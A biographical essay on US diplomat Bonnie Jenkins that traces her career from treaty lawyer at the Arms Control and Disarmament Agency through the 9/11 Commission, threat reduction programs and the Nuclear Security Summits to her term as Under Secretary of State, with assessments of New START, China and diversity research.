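# Bonnie Jenkins: a career from arms control law to Under Secretary of State

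## Legal training, treaty work and the 9/11 Commission, to 2009

Bonnie Denise Jenkins is an American lawyer and diplomat who has worked on controlling weapons of mass destruction since about 1990. She started as a treaty lawyer and rose to Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, a post she held from July 2021 until the end of 2024. She was the first African American to serve as an under secretary at the State Department. Her career matters partly because of its timing. She learned arms control through binding treaties with inspectors, saw several of them fail or lapse, and later promoted a voluntary US declaration on military artificial intelligence.

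Arms control means agreements that limit the weapons states hold or how they use them. Nonproliferation means efforts to stop more states from acquiring weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a term that covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and usually radiological ones. Threat reduction, Jenkins's field after 2009, deals with terrorists and other non-state actors.

Governments can limit weapons through a treaty or a political commitment. A treaty binds its parties in international law. A US president can ratify one only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, and a party that wants to leave normally has to give notice and wait some months. A political commitment is a promise between governments with no legal force, so no legislature has to approve it and a later government can drop it. It can be made faster than a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union opened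 talks on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1982 and signed it in July 1991. That autumn, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced, eight days apart, that they would each pull back thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Those pledges included no inspections, so neither side could properly check what the other had done.

Jenkins supports keeping arms control agreements and building on them. "Once you get it, you keep it," she said of arms control treaties in a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, adding that if something is missing, countries should negotiate an addition. Her example was the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. (She called it a treaty, though in US law it was a political commitment and the Senate never consented to it.) She argued that Iran had let the inspectors in and was complying, and asked why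 it would negotiate with Washington again.

That is a good argument when the other side has kept its word. It is weaker for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. Jenkins gave another reason for regretting that withdrawal in Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Bonnie Jenkins*, a conference interview. She said that governments that lose a treaty also lose the monitoring and regular dialogue that came with it.

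### Albany, and a meeting at the Pentagon

Jenkins grew up in the South Bronx and went to the Spence School, a private school in Manhattan, through A Better Chance, a nonprofit that places young people of color in selective secondary schools. She earned a bachelor's degree in psychology and black studies from Amherst College in 1982, then degrees in law and public administration in Albany in 1988.

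Jenkins earned her law degree from Albany Law School and her master's in public administration from the State University of New York. Some profiles wrongly credit both degrees to the state university, but the law school is a separate, private institution. Torello's *Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins '88 to Deliver Commencement Keynote*, written for the law school in 2022, lists the two degrees separately and places her in the law school's class of 1988. Better Chance's *Bonnie Jenkins* also attributes the degrees to separate schools. She later earned a master of laws in international and comparative law from Georgetown (1995) and a doctorate in international relations from the University of Virginia (2005).

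After early jobs in city and state government, Jenkins entered federal service as a Presidential Management Fellow, through a program that places people with graduate degrees in government agencies. She joined the Pentagon's international law section with no idea what to specialize in. One day, a little bored, she asked her mentor if she could come along to a meeting where officials from several departments were working out instructions for a US delegation negotiating abroad on strategic nuclear weapons. Heeley's *Drinks With Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins* identifies the treaty as START. In the Effective Altruism interview, Jenkins said "I just fell in love with it" and described her entry into the field as "totally by accident."

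She had come to the place where the US government forms its negotiating positions. A delegation overseas cannot agree to much on its own authority. It works from written instructions, which the agencies in Washington must first settle among themselves. On strategic arms in those years, those agencies included the State Department, the Pentagon's civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies, each with interests to protect. The Joint Chiefs would worry about a limit on a weapon they wanted to keep, and the intelligence agencies about whether they could catch the other side cheating. When working-level officials could not agree, the question went to more senior committees and, if necessary, to the president. The delegation then presented the position, reported the answer, and waited while Washington argued about the reply.

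Jenkins later described the "clearance" process to 80,000 Hours. Every paper goes to each office with a stake in it, which reads it and can object. Scientists take part because a diplomat may otherwise promise something technically impossible, and they often cross out a line. In her experience, more people had to sign off at the Pentagon than at the State Department, though both had plenty of bureaucracy.

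### Treaty lawyer at ACDA

From the Pentagon, Jenkins moved to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), where she was a legal adviser from 1990 to 1998, according to *Bonnie Jenkins*, a short biography from the American Academy of Diplomacy. Congress had created ACDA in 1961 as an independent agency, so someone in those interagency meetings had arms control as their main job, while the Pentagon was responsible for military forces and the State Department for relations with other governments. ACDA merged into the State Department in 1999.

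A legal adviser to a delegation helps turn what the negotiators think they have agreed into sound legal text. The lawyer checks that a term means the same thing in every article, that the draft stays within the delegation's instructions, and that the United States could carry it out under its Constitution. This last check can be awkward. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows international inspectors into private chemical plants, whose owners the Fourth Amendment protects against unreasonable searches. Congress dealt with the conflict in 1998 by providing for search warrants where an owner refuses entry.

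After treaties were signed, Jenkins also helped the administration seek the Senate's consent and advised the organizations that put treaties into effect, according to the American Academy of Diplomacy. She is best described as an adviser on the treaties, since nothing links her to a particular clause and treaties of this size come out of large delegations and years of argument in Washington.

One of the treaties on her list was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in November 1990. It limited the tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters each bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each bloc could have 20,000 tanks, for example. The parties exchanged detailed figures every year and sent inspectors to count the equipment. They destroyed more than 50,000 pieces under the treaty. Russia stopped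 taking part in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further and bans a whole class of weapon. Members declare their stocks and destroy them under the watch of inspectors, who also visit industrial plants that handle chemicals of concern. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection on another's territory, although none did in the convention's first 25 years. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Jenkins contrasted this with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors and, when she spoke, had a support staff of three. She blamed the United States for the failure of earlier negotiations to add verification. She said states could strengthen the convention at any time, with no legal obstacle, but are not ready to.

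The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, for any purpose. Verification relies mainly on a global network, planned at 337 stations and laboratories, that detects seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. Most of the network has been built, and it works. The treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and some, including the United States, have not. Bill Clinton signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

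Jenkins started her doctorate at Virginia the following year, and her subject seems like a response to the test ban vote. Her dissertation, *Why International Instruments to Combat Nuclear Proliferation Succeed or Fail*, looked for the explanation in how international and domestic factors interact. The test ban is an obvious case for that approach, whether or not she had it in mind. American negotiators got most of the world to accept a text and then lost at home. An account that considered only relations between states, such as threats and verification, would have trouble explaining that result.

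### Three commissions

After leaving ACDA, Jenkins worked for a series of official inquiries. She was general counsel to a commission, led by former CIA director John Deutch, on how the federal government organizes itself against the spread of WMD. It reported in July 1999 that the government was not effectively organized to do this, with responsibility scattered over many agencies and too little direction from the top. She was then a consultant to the National Commission on Terrorism, whose June 2000 report urged a more aggressive policy, including looser rules on the CIA's recruitment of informants with violent pasts.

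Jenkins worked in 2003 and 2004 on the staff of the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. The staff worked in nine teams, one of which handled international counterterrorism policy, according to Indiana University's *Lee H. Hamilton 9/11 Commission Papers, 2003-2005*. The commission's final report (9/11 Commission, 2004) lists her as counsel, a grade below the senior counsels who led teams. According to the American Academy of Diplomacy, she was the lead staff member on counterterrorism policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's civilian leadership, and on US military plans against al-Qaeda before the attacks.

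Her findings on both went into the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 6*, on the military, which the staff presented at a hearing in March 2004. The statement was a collective product, but the staff credited five people with much of the investigative work, listing Jenkins first, followed by Michael Hurley, Alexis Albion, Ernest May and Steve Dunne.

They described a government that had many plans but little confidence about where to strike. On August 20, 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. The missiles hit their targets but killed no terrorist leader. Military planners continued to draw up options and had thirteen by the summer of 2000, but neither Clinton nor George W. Bush used any of them before September 11.

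Officials repeatedly cited a lack of "actionable intelligence", precise knowledge of where Osama bin Laden would be and for how long. The staff examined three occasions when officials considered a strike. In December 1998 the CIA had a report that he was in Kandahar. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, described the choice as weighing 50 percent confidence in the intelligence against perhaps 300 casualties. In February 1999 bin Laden seemed to be visiting a desert hunting camp, but officials feared killing princes from the United Arab Emirates, a US ally. In May 1999 sources tracked him in Kandahar over five nights. George Tenet, the CIA director, said each case had depended on a single uncorroborated source. Some of his officers disagreed, and the one in charge in the field still thought the desert camp had been a lost chance.

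The episode closest to Jenkins's own assignment began in September 1998, when counterterrorism officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote an eight-part strategy for a more aggressive posture. They warned that after new "horrific attacks" the country would have to act without a plan. An assistant secretary took the paper to Jan Lodal, deputy to the Pentagon's policy chief, but it went no further. The lead author remembered hearing that Lodal found it too aggressive. The assistant secretary could not recall what Lodal had said, and Lodal could not recall the paper. Three years later the office was weaker still, because its assistant secretary had left on the day Bush took office and the post was vacant on September 11.

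The 9/11 Commission staff found no evidence of new military plans against al-Qaeda in Bush's first months. They also reported that civilian and military officials at the Defense Department "state flatly" that neither Congress nor the public would have supported a large operation in Afghanistan before the attacks. The officials were probably right, but they had an interest in saying so, and no president had asked Congress to support such an operation.

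### The Ford Foundation and the reserves

From 2005 to 2009 Jenkins was program officer for US foreign and security policy at the Ford Foundation in New York, where she made grants to groups that wanted a wider public debate on those subjects. She said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Maker Gains Insight While on Active Duty* (2007) that one aim was to bring retired military people into the debate. She also visited several cities to ask how they would cope with a disaster such as a WMD attack or an earthquake, reasoning that cities have to respond before the federal government can.

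In 2006 she published "Combating Nuclear Terrorism: Addressing Nonstate Actor Motivations", an article about why a group would want a nuclear bomb. Most policy against nuclear terrorism concentrates instead on securing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, since nobody can build a bomb without one or the other.

Throughout this period she also served part-time in the military reserves, where the normal commitment was a weekend a month and two weeks a year. She enlisted in the Air Force Reserve while at law school, worked as a paralegal, and in 1992 became an officer in the Naval Reserve, where she went into intelligence. 80,000 Hours lists four years in the Air Force Reserve and 17 in the Naval Reserve. Jenkins said she served 22 years altogether, and in 2021 told the Senate "over 20".

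In March 2006 the Navy called her up to serve in Iraq, and she trained for two weeks at an Army base in South Carolina. The officer she was due to replace then stayed on, so the Navy sent her instead to US Central Command in Tampa, where she led teams that developed targets connected with WMD and ballistic missiles. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the work involved identifying targets, choosing the weapon and estimating the collateral damage, much the same calculation she had examined for the commission two years earlier. She supported the war in Afghanistan but had often questioned the one in Iraq, and she went because she had made the commitment years before. She retired from the reserve in 2008 as a lieutenant commander.

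## Threat reduction ambassador and founder of WCAPS, 2009–2021

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left nuclear weapons in four new states, along with poorly guarded bomb material, chemical weapons and thousands of weapons scientists whose pay had stopped. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to fund a U.S. program, Cooperative Threat Reduction, that paid to dismantle missiles and submarines, fence and lock storage sites, and find civilian work for the scientists. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited. By 2013 the program had helped deactivate about 7,600 strategic warheads.

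Threat reduction was different from the treaties Jenkins had worked on in the 1990s. One government pays for work in another country that both governments want done, and sends people to make sure it happens.

After September 11, US agencies extended threat reduction programs to other regions. The Energy and State Departments were the first to expand into Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and the Defense Department followed as Congress authorized it to spend outside the former Soviet Union. In *The Future Role of the G-8 Global Partnership* (2010), a paper for the Stanley Foundation, Jenkins put US spending at $1 billion a year in Russia and its neighbors and $450 million everywhere else. By then, programs for weapons scientists had reached Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Indonesia and Malaysia.

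Russia, meanwhile, wanted to end the program, which its officials considered outdated, and said it could secure its own sites. The main agreement behind the work expired in 2013, and late in 2014 Russia told the United States that it would end most of the remaining joint security work at its nuclear facilities. Jenkins told 80,000 Hours that it is good news when a country needs less help, because the money can go elsewhere, but she regretted the loss of access. American teams had been able to visit the sites secured with American money and check that the fences and alarms still worked. After the visits stopped, the United States had to rely on Russia's assurances.

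### What the coordinator could decide

The Senate confirmed Jenkins in June 2009 as the State Department's first Coordinator for Threat Reduction Programs, with the rank of ambassador. She was responsible for a subject instead of a country, so she might be in Africa one week and Indonesia the next.

Jenkins had less power than her title suggested. According to the State Department, she oversaw its part in joint efforts with other agencies and led its diplomacy on nuclear security. Separate offices in the nonproliferation bureau ran the State Department's programs, and the Defense and Energy Departments ran much bigger ones with their own budgets. She could call a meeting, speak for the United States abroad, and press another government to act, but she could not move another department's money or order it to drop a project, and any large pledge depended on Congress. According to a 2010 profile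 from Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, her superior was Ellen Tauscher, who held the under secretary's post that Jenkins would later fill.

She had to compete for attention inside her own department too. When a senior official visited a country, the bureau for that region drew up a list of perhaps five subjects to raise. Jenkins wanted weapons of mass destruction on every list, but the bureaus often left them off. She told 80,000 Hours that a coordinator also has to recognize when colleagues will never agree, and stop spending time on them.

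In the same interview she said that getting people around a table is necessary but only a start, and that talks have to lead to action. She pointed out that her colleagues had deliberately used the word "action" in their documents, with "action plans" for the nuclear summits and "action packages" for global health. The programs themselves were better evidence of action than these names, which committed nobody to anything. She preferred programs to policy work. "I like to see results," she said in Morley's *Getting to Know Bonnie Jenkins*, an interview for *Arms Control Today*.

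### The Nuclear Security Summits

In Prague in April 2009, Barack Obama called for an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later, 47 countries met in Washington to agree on how to do it, and 38 of them sent a president, prime minister or monarch. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

The evidence suggests that Jenkins led the State Department's part of the four Nuclear Security Summits, a process run from the White House, although Aspen Security Forum's *Bonnie D. Jenkins* says she "led all four". CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, credits her with leading "State's team", and she called herself "a State Department representative" when she spoke to Effective Altruism. The US "sherpa", the official who prepares a summit on a leader's behalf, was at first Gary Samore of the White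 House, according to The White House's *Press Briefing to Preview The Nuclear Security Summit*. His deputy, Laura Holgate, later became sherpa herself. Holgate joined the National Security Council staff in August 2009 and recalled in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2026) that she started with a thin file and the job of designing the first meeting. Jenkins's job was still large, since US diplomats had to go to governments one by one and ask what they would bring.

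The point of the meeting was for each leader to bring a specific promise, which the organizers called a "house gift". Holgate thought that experts already knew how to protect nuclear material, but that governments lacked the will to make expensive decisions. Groups of countries later made joint promises, or "gift baskets", that went further than the communiqué, which needed everyone's consent. Neither the promises nor the communiqué was legally binding.

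Counts of the summit commitments vary. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) lists more than 260 national commitments at the first three summits, over three quarters of them carried out, and nearly 90 more at the last. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in a report for two arms control groups also titled *The Nuclear Security Summits*, counted more than 935 over the four summits. They seem to have counted many smaller steps separately. Both figures rely on what governments reported about themselves, because there were no inspectors.

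The removals of material are more solid. According to the White House, countries removed highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, or confirmed that they had diluted the uranium. The total was enough material for over 150 weapons. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium and finished in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. Jenkins's favorite example was Japan, which shipped out more than 500 kilograms of uranium and plutonium from a single research facility in 2016.

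The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, so 150 weapons' worth would be around 4 tonnes. The world had about 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material, so the summits dealt with roughly 0.2 percent of it. Most of the rest was in military stocks, which the nuclear powers did not want to discuss. I would not judge the summits by weight alone, and neither did their organizers, because a civilian research reactor is usually easier to steal from than a weapons depot.

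Kutchesfahani and colleagues also report that the number of countries with such material fell from more than 50 to 22, though some of that fall happened before 2010. They credit at least eight participating countries with eliminating their stocks during the summit years.

Leaders' voluntary promises at the summits also helped bring a binding agreement into force. A 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material extended the treaty from material in international transit to civilian material in storage and use. Ordinary diplomacy had not secured enough ratifications for the amendment to take effect, but their number rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, and it took effect that May.

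The four-year goal was always doubtful. In New Paradigms Forum's *Controlling Nuclear Materials Worldwide*, a former Navy Reserve colleague of Jenkins supported the aim but repeated the skeptics' question: "All nuclear material? Everywhere?" The work was unfinished when the deadline passed in 2013. Russia did not attend the last summit. The IAEA's ministerial meeting in 2024 was supposed to carry on the work, but delegations could not agree on a final statement. Holgate wrote in 2026 that stocks of nuclear material were still growing and that attention had faded.

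### The Global Partnership

Jenkins had more direct authority in the Global Partnership, where she was the US representative. The G8 countries set it up in 2002 and pledged up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. The money was mostly for scrapping Russia's retired nuclear submarines and destroying its chemical weapons. By 2012 the members had allocated about $21 billion, according to the State Department.

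The ten-year term was nearing its end when Jenkins took office. In her 2010 paper, she argued for an extension with more members and wider geographic coverage, because terrorists could look for material anywhere. Canada had already proposed the extension, and Obama had offered up to $10 billion more. Jenkins traveled to Germany and other places to argue for it, and the G8 leaders agreed at Deauville in May 2011.

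German officials had worried about the cost during a recession, and about whether anyone could tell if smaller projects worked. The second worry was reasonable, because it is much harder to tell what a workshop on laboratory security has prevented than to count scrapped submarines. In the Arms Control Association's *Global Partnership Revamped in 2012*, a Canadian official said such concerns had "largely abated" because the new projects were getting measurable results. However, Canada had pushed for the extension, and the German officials did not reply to the magazine's questions.

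The United States chaired the partnership in 2012, which put Jenkins in charge of adapting it. She lengthened the meetings and invited international organizations, partly to avoid paying for the same work twice. Non-G8 countries, which had usually attended two of the four meetings each year, now came to all of them. Members set up five subgroups, on biosecurity, chemical security, nuclear and radiological security, training centers, and recruitment. They funded projects in Brazil, Libya and Nigeria. One of the first joint biosecurity projects concerned rinderpest, a cattle disease that vets had eradicated in 2011 but whose virus survived in laboratory stocks. Mexico joined in December 2012 as the first Latin American member.

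The new money was less certain than the old because Washington's $10 billion needed congressional approval and the other members promised to keep paying without naming a total. But they gained flexibility. In *Global Partners to Pick Up Summit Work* (Davenport, 2016), a British official described the nuclear subgroup's method as "matchmaking" between countries with money or expertise and countries with a need. Sweden, for example, paid for more than a dozen projects in Ukraine and Russia in 2013, including better protection at a Russian shipyard.

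Russia's membership ended in 2014, when the other G8 countries suspended it over Crimea. The partnership had 29 members by early 2016 but still none from Africa or the Middle East, two of the regions it most wanted to work in. Jenkins told Davenport that partnership countries had done all the work of destroying the chemical weapons taken out of Syria. That is probably the partnership's clearest result from those years, though the countries would have had strong reasons to do it without the partnership.

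### Disease, laboratories and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Global Health Security Agenda began in 2013, when a White House colleague of Jenkins hosted officials from about ten departments and agencies in her basement one weekend to discuss, over wine, why outbreaks of infectious disease kept happening. The World Health Organization (WHO) already had binding rules that required every country to be able to detect and contain an outbreak, but according to Jenkins, fewer than 30 percent of countries said they could. She thought the real figure might be lower because the countries had assessed themselves.

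The group decided on an international effort to help countries meet the rules they had already accepted. They launched it in Washington in February 2014, while snow had most of the government closed. About 20 people from other countries had arrived before the storm, and the head of the WHO joined by video from Geneva. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa became known a month later.

Countries divided the work into 11 packages, on subjects such as immunization, laboratories and drug-resistant infections. Jenkins worked on prevention, especially keeping dangerous pathogens from people who might misuse them. She also recruited nongovernmental groups. Holgate co-led the wider effort from the White House, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

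Jenkins's evidence that it helped comes mainly from Liberia, which she visited when Ebola returned there after the first epidemic. Health workers had become much better at detecting the disease. But when a man fell ill outside a conference she was attending, there was no ambulance to fetch him, and some hospitals did not always have water. She concluded that disease control depends on a country's general development, which is a much bigger job than any of the 11 packages.

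Congress had voted emergency money for Ebola, including funds for long-term work in other countries. In February 2016, the administration asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight Zika. When Congress did not act, the White House moved $589 million in April, most of it from Ebola funds. "We kept saying, 'Don't take money from GHSA,'" Jenkins recalled. Officials had good reason to respond to an epidemic that was harming newborn babies, but the transfer left less money for countries that had no outbreak that year and so had nobody in Washington making an urgent case for them.

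Jenkins also saw the limits of treaties in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, which she considered a weakness, and this also affects how it deals with new technology. Its members discuss such advances every year, but they have no body that can act on what they hear. Jenkins blames American officials for the lack of verification. In 2001, those officials argued that the proposed inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories.

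Jenkins's description of the field gives that argument some support. She told Effective Altruism that everything in biology is "dual-use", meaning that whatever helps prevent a disease can also help create one. An inspector who finds a fermenter and a stock of anthrax may be in a vaccine laboratory rather than a weapons facility. Inspections could still make cheating riskier, but they would be less conclusive than counting tanks or missiles.

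In its threat reduction work, the United States worked with laboratories, paying for fences, locks and entry badges and training scientists in what specialists call security culture. Jenkins compared it to locking the doors and windows when leaving home. Scientists could take the advice as an accusation, so she spent a lot of time assuring them it was not one.

### When administrations change

By 2019 Jenkins worried about how much of this would last. She told Effective Altruism that every new administration has its own priorities, and that policy attention and funding can fall when nuclear terrorism becomes a lower one. She had heard that the training of scientists had already gone backwards. Her old post had been vacant since she left in January 2017.

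She did not think the work had stopped, or that the problem was unique to Donald Trump. She said the health effort still had meetings and funding. The Zika episode happened under Obama, who cared about these subjects and had appointed her. Prevention programs can lose their budgets when a new president takes office, or in any year when a new emergency arises.

### WCAPS

Jenkins founded Women of Color Advancing Peace, Security and Conflict Transformation (WCAPS) in 2017, after leaving government. She had wanted to do it for years. Since the 1990s she had often been the only woman or the only person of color in meetings. She had also found her career by accident, and thought that others who might be good at the work never heard of it. Another reason was that women of color often suffer most from problems such as food and water shortages but have little say in policy.

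WCAPS tried to increase the supply of candidates and change the institutions that might hire them. It offered mentoring, training, podcasts and webinars, and helped members find jobs. Its working groups covered cybersecurity, climate change, global health, and weapons of mass destruction and national security. Members could use these groups to build expertise and become known for it, which matters in Washington, where people judge each other by the panels they speak on and the articles they publish. Jenkins also talked to institutions' leaders because she thought they could change a workplace faster than junior staff could.

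In 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Jenkins and her colleague Neda Shaheen wrote an open letter, "Standing Together Against Racism and Discrimination". Almost 200 organizations and experts in the field signed it within days, according to Cirincione and Brown of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supports work on nuclear weapons. The signatories committed to changes such as diversifying their boards, giving more prominence to people of color, and hiring from local and low-income communities.

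Jenkins said she wanted to stop organizations from ticking a box and declaring themselves finished. That June she founded Organizations in Solidarity to carry on the effort. The letter's two hundred signatures show that the field's leaders wanted to be on the list, but the promise was voluntary, and only their hiring and board appointments over the following years could show whether they meant it. Jenkins left WCAPS in 2021 to return to the State Department.

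### Do diverse teams make better security policy?

Jenkins told Effective Altruism that people with similar backgrounds agree with one another too easily, and that nobody knows which good ideas they have missed.

Jenkins cited studies of peace negotiations, and the research partly supports her argument. Krause, Krause and Bränfors (2018) examined 82 peace agreements from 1989 to 2011 and found that peace lasted longer where women had signed. But women signed few of the agreements, and parties that are serious about peace may also be more willing to include women. The study also looked at women's participation, so it offers little evidence about race.

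Her second example was the nuclear summits. Women did much of the planning, though the first sherpa, Samore, was a man. She said the women's inclusive approach helped to keep Israel, Pakistan and India, or Armenia and Azerbaijan, in the same discussion. It may have helped, but Holgate, one of the women who ran the summits, emphasized Obama's "star power", a carefully chosen guest list, and a process outside the UN's usual procedures. The subject was also unusually easy to agree on, since no government wants terrorists to have a bomb.

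Jenkins also said that businesses had embraced diversity because it makes them more money. The best-known evidence that it does came from the consultancy McKinsey. Green and Hand (2024) tried to reproduce McKinsey's results with large American companies and found no significant link between the racial and ethnic mix of executives and profits.

Research on teams in general is mixed. Horwitz and Horwitz (2007) combined earlier studies and found that teams with varied expertise and experience did better, while a mix of race, sex or age made no clear difference. Sommers (2006) got a result closer to what Jenkins describes. He had 29 mock juries consider a case with a Black defendant, and the racially mixed juries discussed a wider range of information than the all-white ones. White jurors in the mixed groups also made fewer factual errors.

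That supports her point about complacent discussion better than her claim about results. None of these studies looked at officials making arms control policy, where it can take decades to find out whether a decision was good. Her argument about fairness does not depend on evidence about results. She told Cirincione and Brown that she had heard from many people who gave up on a career because someone told them they could not do it.

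## Under Secretary of State, 2021–2024

Jenkins returned to the State Department in July 2021 in the post that Ellen Tauscher had held above her in 2009. As a coordinator she had depended on other people's programs, but now three bureaus reported to her. She described them in her testimony to a House committee, *AUKUS Implementation and Challenges to International Security and Arms Control* (2024). One dealt with arms control and deterrence, including whether other countries were keeping their agreements. Another dealt with nonproliferation, including the threat reduction programs. The third, Political-Military Affairs, handled arms sales and military aid, so Jenkins was responsible for both arms control and arms exports.

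An assistant secretary ran each bureau day to day. The under secretary also holds the title of senior adviser to the president and the secretary of state on arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament, a role that dates from ACDA's merger into the department. Jenkins could attend National Security Council meetings on those subjects at the president's direction. She could also give the president her views, but only through the secretary of state.

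Officials outside Jenkins's office made the largest decisions. The president and his White House staff decided whether to offer Russia or China a deal, and on what terms. The Pentagon estimated how many nuclear weapons the country needed and shared the job of building and maintaining them with the Energy Department.

### A narrow confirmation

Jenkins set out her priorities at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on April 28, 2021, published as *Nominations* (2021). She wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear war through arms control, limit the growth of Russian and Chinese nuclear forces, strengthen biosecurity, hold users of chemical weapons to account, and promote a diverse workforce.

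Jim Risch of Idaho, the committee's senior Republican, first asked about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Jenkins said she had worried in 2019 that the United States had no strategy for what would follow its withdrawal. She said she now understood why it had withdrawn, and agreed that Russia had been breaking the treaty. Risch then asked how she would make Russia comply with the agreements it still belonged to. She suggested sanctions, pressure from allies and work through international organizations, which added little because Washington was already doing all three.

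He also read out a line he said she had written in 2019, "Men make nuclear weapons more dangerous," and kept asking what it meant. Jenkins did not recall the line. She said she had argued for including a wider range of people in discussions, and cited research on women and lasting peace agreements. That research is about ending wars, so it did little to answer his question.

Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, wanted a commitment to modernize the nuclear arsenal. Jenkins said she supported a safe and effective arsenal, but that the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department led on modernization. Among the Democrats, Ed Markey of Massachusetts hoped Biden would return to an Obama-era finding that the United States could cut its deployed weapons by up to a third. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked about a further treaty with Russia, and she said "the idea would be deeper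 cuts" if talks went well. Others wanted human rights to count for more in arms sales, and she promised it would not be "business as usual."

Jenkins addressed the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, in a written answer. Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States from it in 2020. She thought that was a mistake, but said that rejoining while Russia was in violation was a different question. Her rule about keeping existing treaties gave little guidance on whether to rejoin one. The administration decided a month later to stay out.

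The nomination then waited 56 days on the Senate floor. Menendez (2021), the committee's chairman, called the delay "a travesty" in *Nomination of Bonnie D. Jenkins*. The Senate confirmed her 52 to 48 on July 21, 2021. Susan Collins and Rand Paul were the only Republicans in favor, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2021). She started the next day. The Belfer Center's *Project on Managing the Atom Congratulates Ambassador Bonnie Jenkins on Confirmation* describes her as the first African American to hold the rank of under secretary of state.

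Risch had told her that any new arms control agreement must come to the Senate. If every senator votes, a treaty needs 67 votes, 15 more than Jenkins had just received. New START got 71 in 2010, including 13 from Republicans. Senators can oppose a nominee and still support a treaty, but getting a new one through the Senate was going to be difficult even if Russia agreed to it.

### Russia and New START

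New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Biden and Vladimir Putin had extended it by five years in February 2021, before Jenkins took office. The treaty allowed only one extension, so the two countries had until February 2026 to agree on a successor.

In June 2021 the U.S. and Russian presidents agreed to resume the "strategic stability dialogue", regular talks meant to keep either side from thinking it could gain by using nuclear weapons first. The first round took place in July, within days of Jenkins taking office. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks*, she and Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman led a team that included officials from the National Security Council staff and the Defense and Energy Departments.

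In September, Jenkins said the United States wanted new agreements to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including those outside New START, according to ExchangeMonitor's *In First In-Person Appearance, Jenkins Lays Out State's Aims* (2021). Those outside the treaty were mainly short-range weapons, covered only by pledges made in 1991 without inspections. Russia still had perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 of them.

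A second round that month set up working groups. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, called it "just the beginning of the journey," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*. Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia massed troops around Ukraine and invaded in February 2022. The talks had lasted seven months and produced no draft agreement.

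New START broke down more slowly. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. According to Bugos of the Arms Control Association, Ryabkov said in December 2021 that they would resume when the health situation allowed. But in August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, while promising to stay within the limits on warheads. The United States responded by withholding its own data on its forces and notices of their movements.

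Jenkins defended this policy to the Senate in May 2024, in testimony titled *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence* (2024). She said that Putin's suspension had no legal force, and that the American countermeasures were reversible and meant to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia did not return to compliance, and by mid-2023 the United States had largely lost the monitoring and dialogue that Jenkins valued in arms control treaties, although New START was still in force.

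Her arms control bureau wrote the findings that Russia was in violation, but the offers to Moscow came from above her. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed talks without preconditions in June 2023, and Russia turned him down. Jenkins told the Senate that Moscow would discuss arms control only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, which she had no authority to offer and Biden did not intend to do.

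At the May 2024 hearing, Risch dismissed the effort as a fantasy, telling Jenkins, "You are living in la-la land," according to ExchangeMonitor's *Post New START treaty 'la-la land' fantasy, lawmaker says* (2024). Jenkins replied that Russia and China had come back to the table before. They had, but Russia was not fighting an army supplied by the United States on those occasions. In her written testimony, she was more cautious, saying the United States had to prepare for a world without strategic nuclear arms control.

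### China

China has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces. It long argued that the United States and Russia should first cut theirs, which are several times larger. In 2021 Jenkins told senators she cared more about results than about the form of any talks, and favored meeting China separately from Russia. By her 2024 testimony, the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 500 operational warheads and would probably have over 1,000 by 2030.

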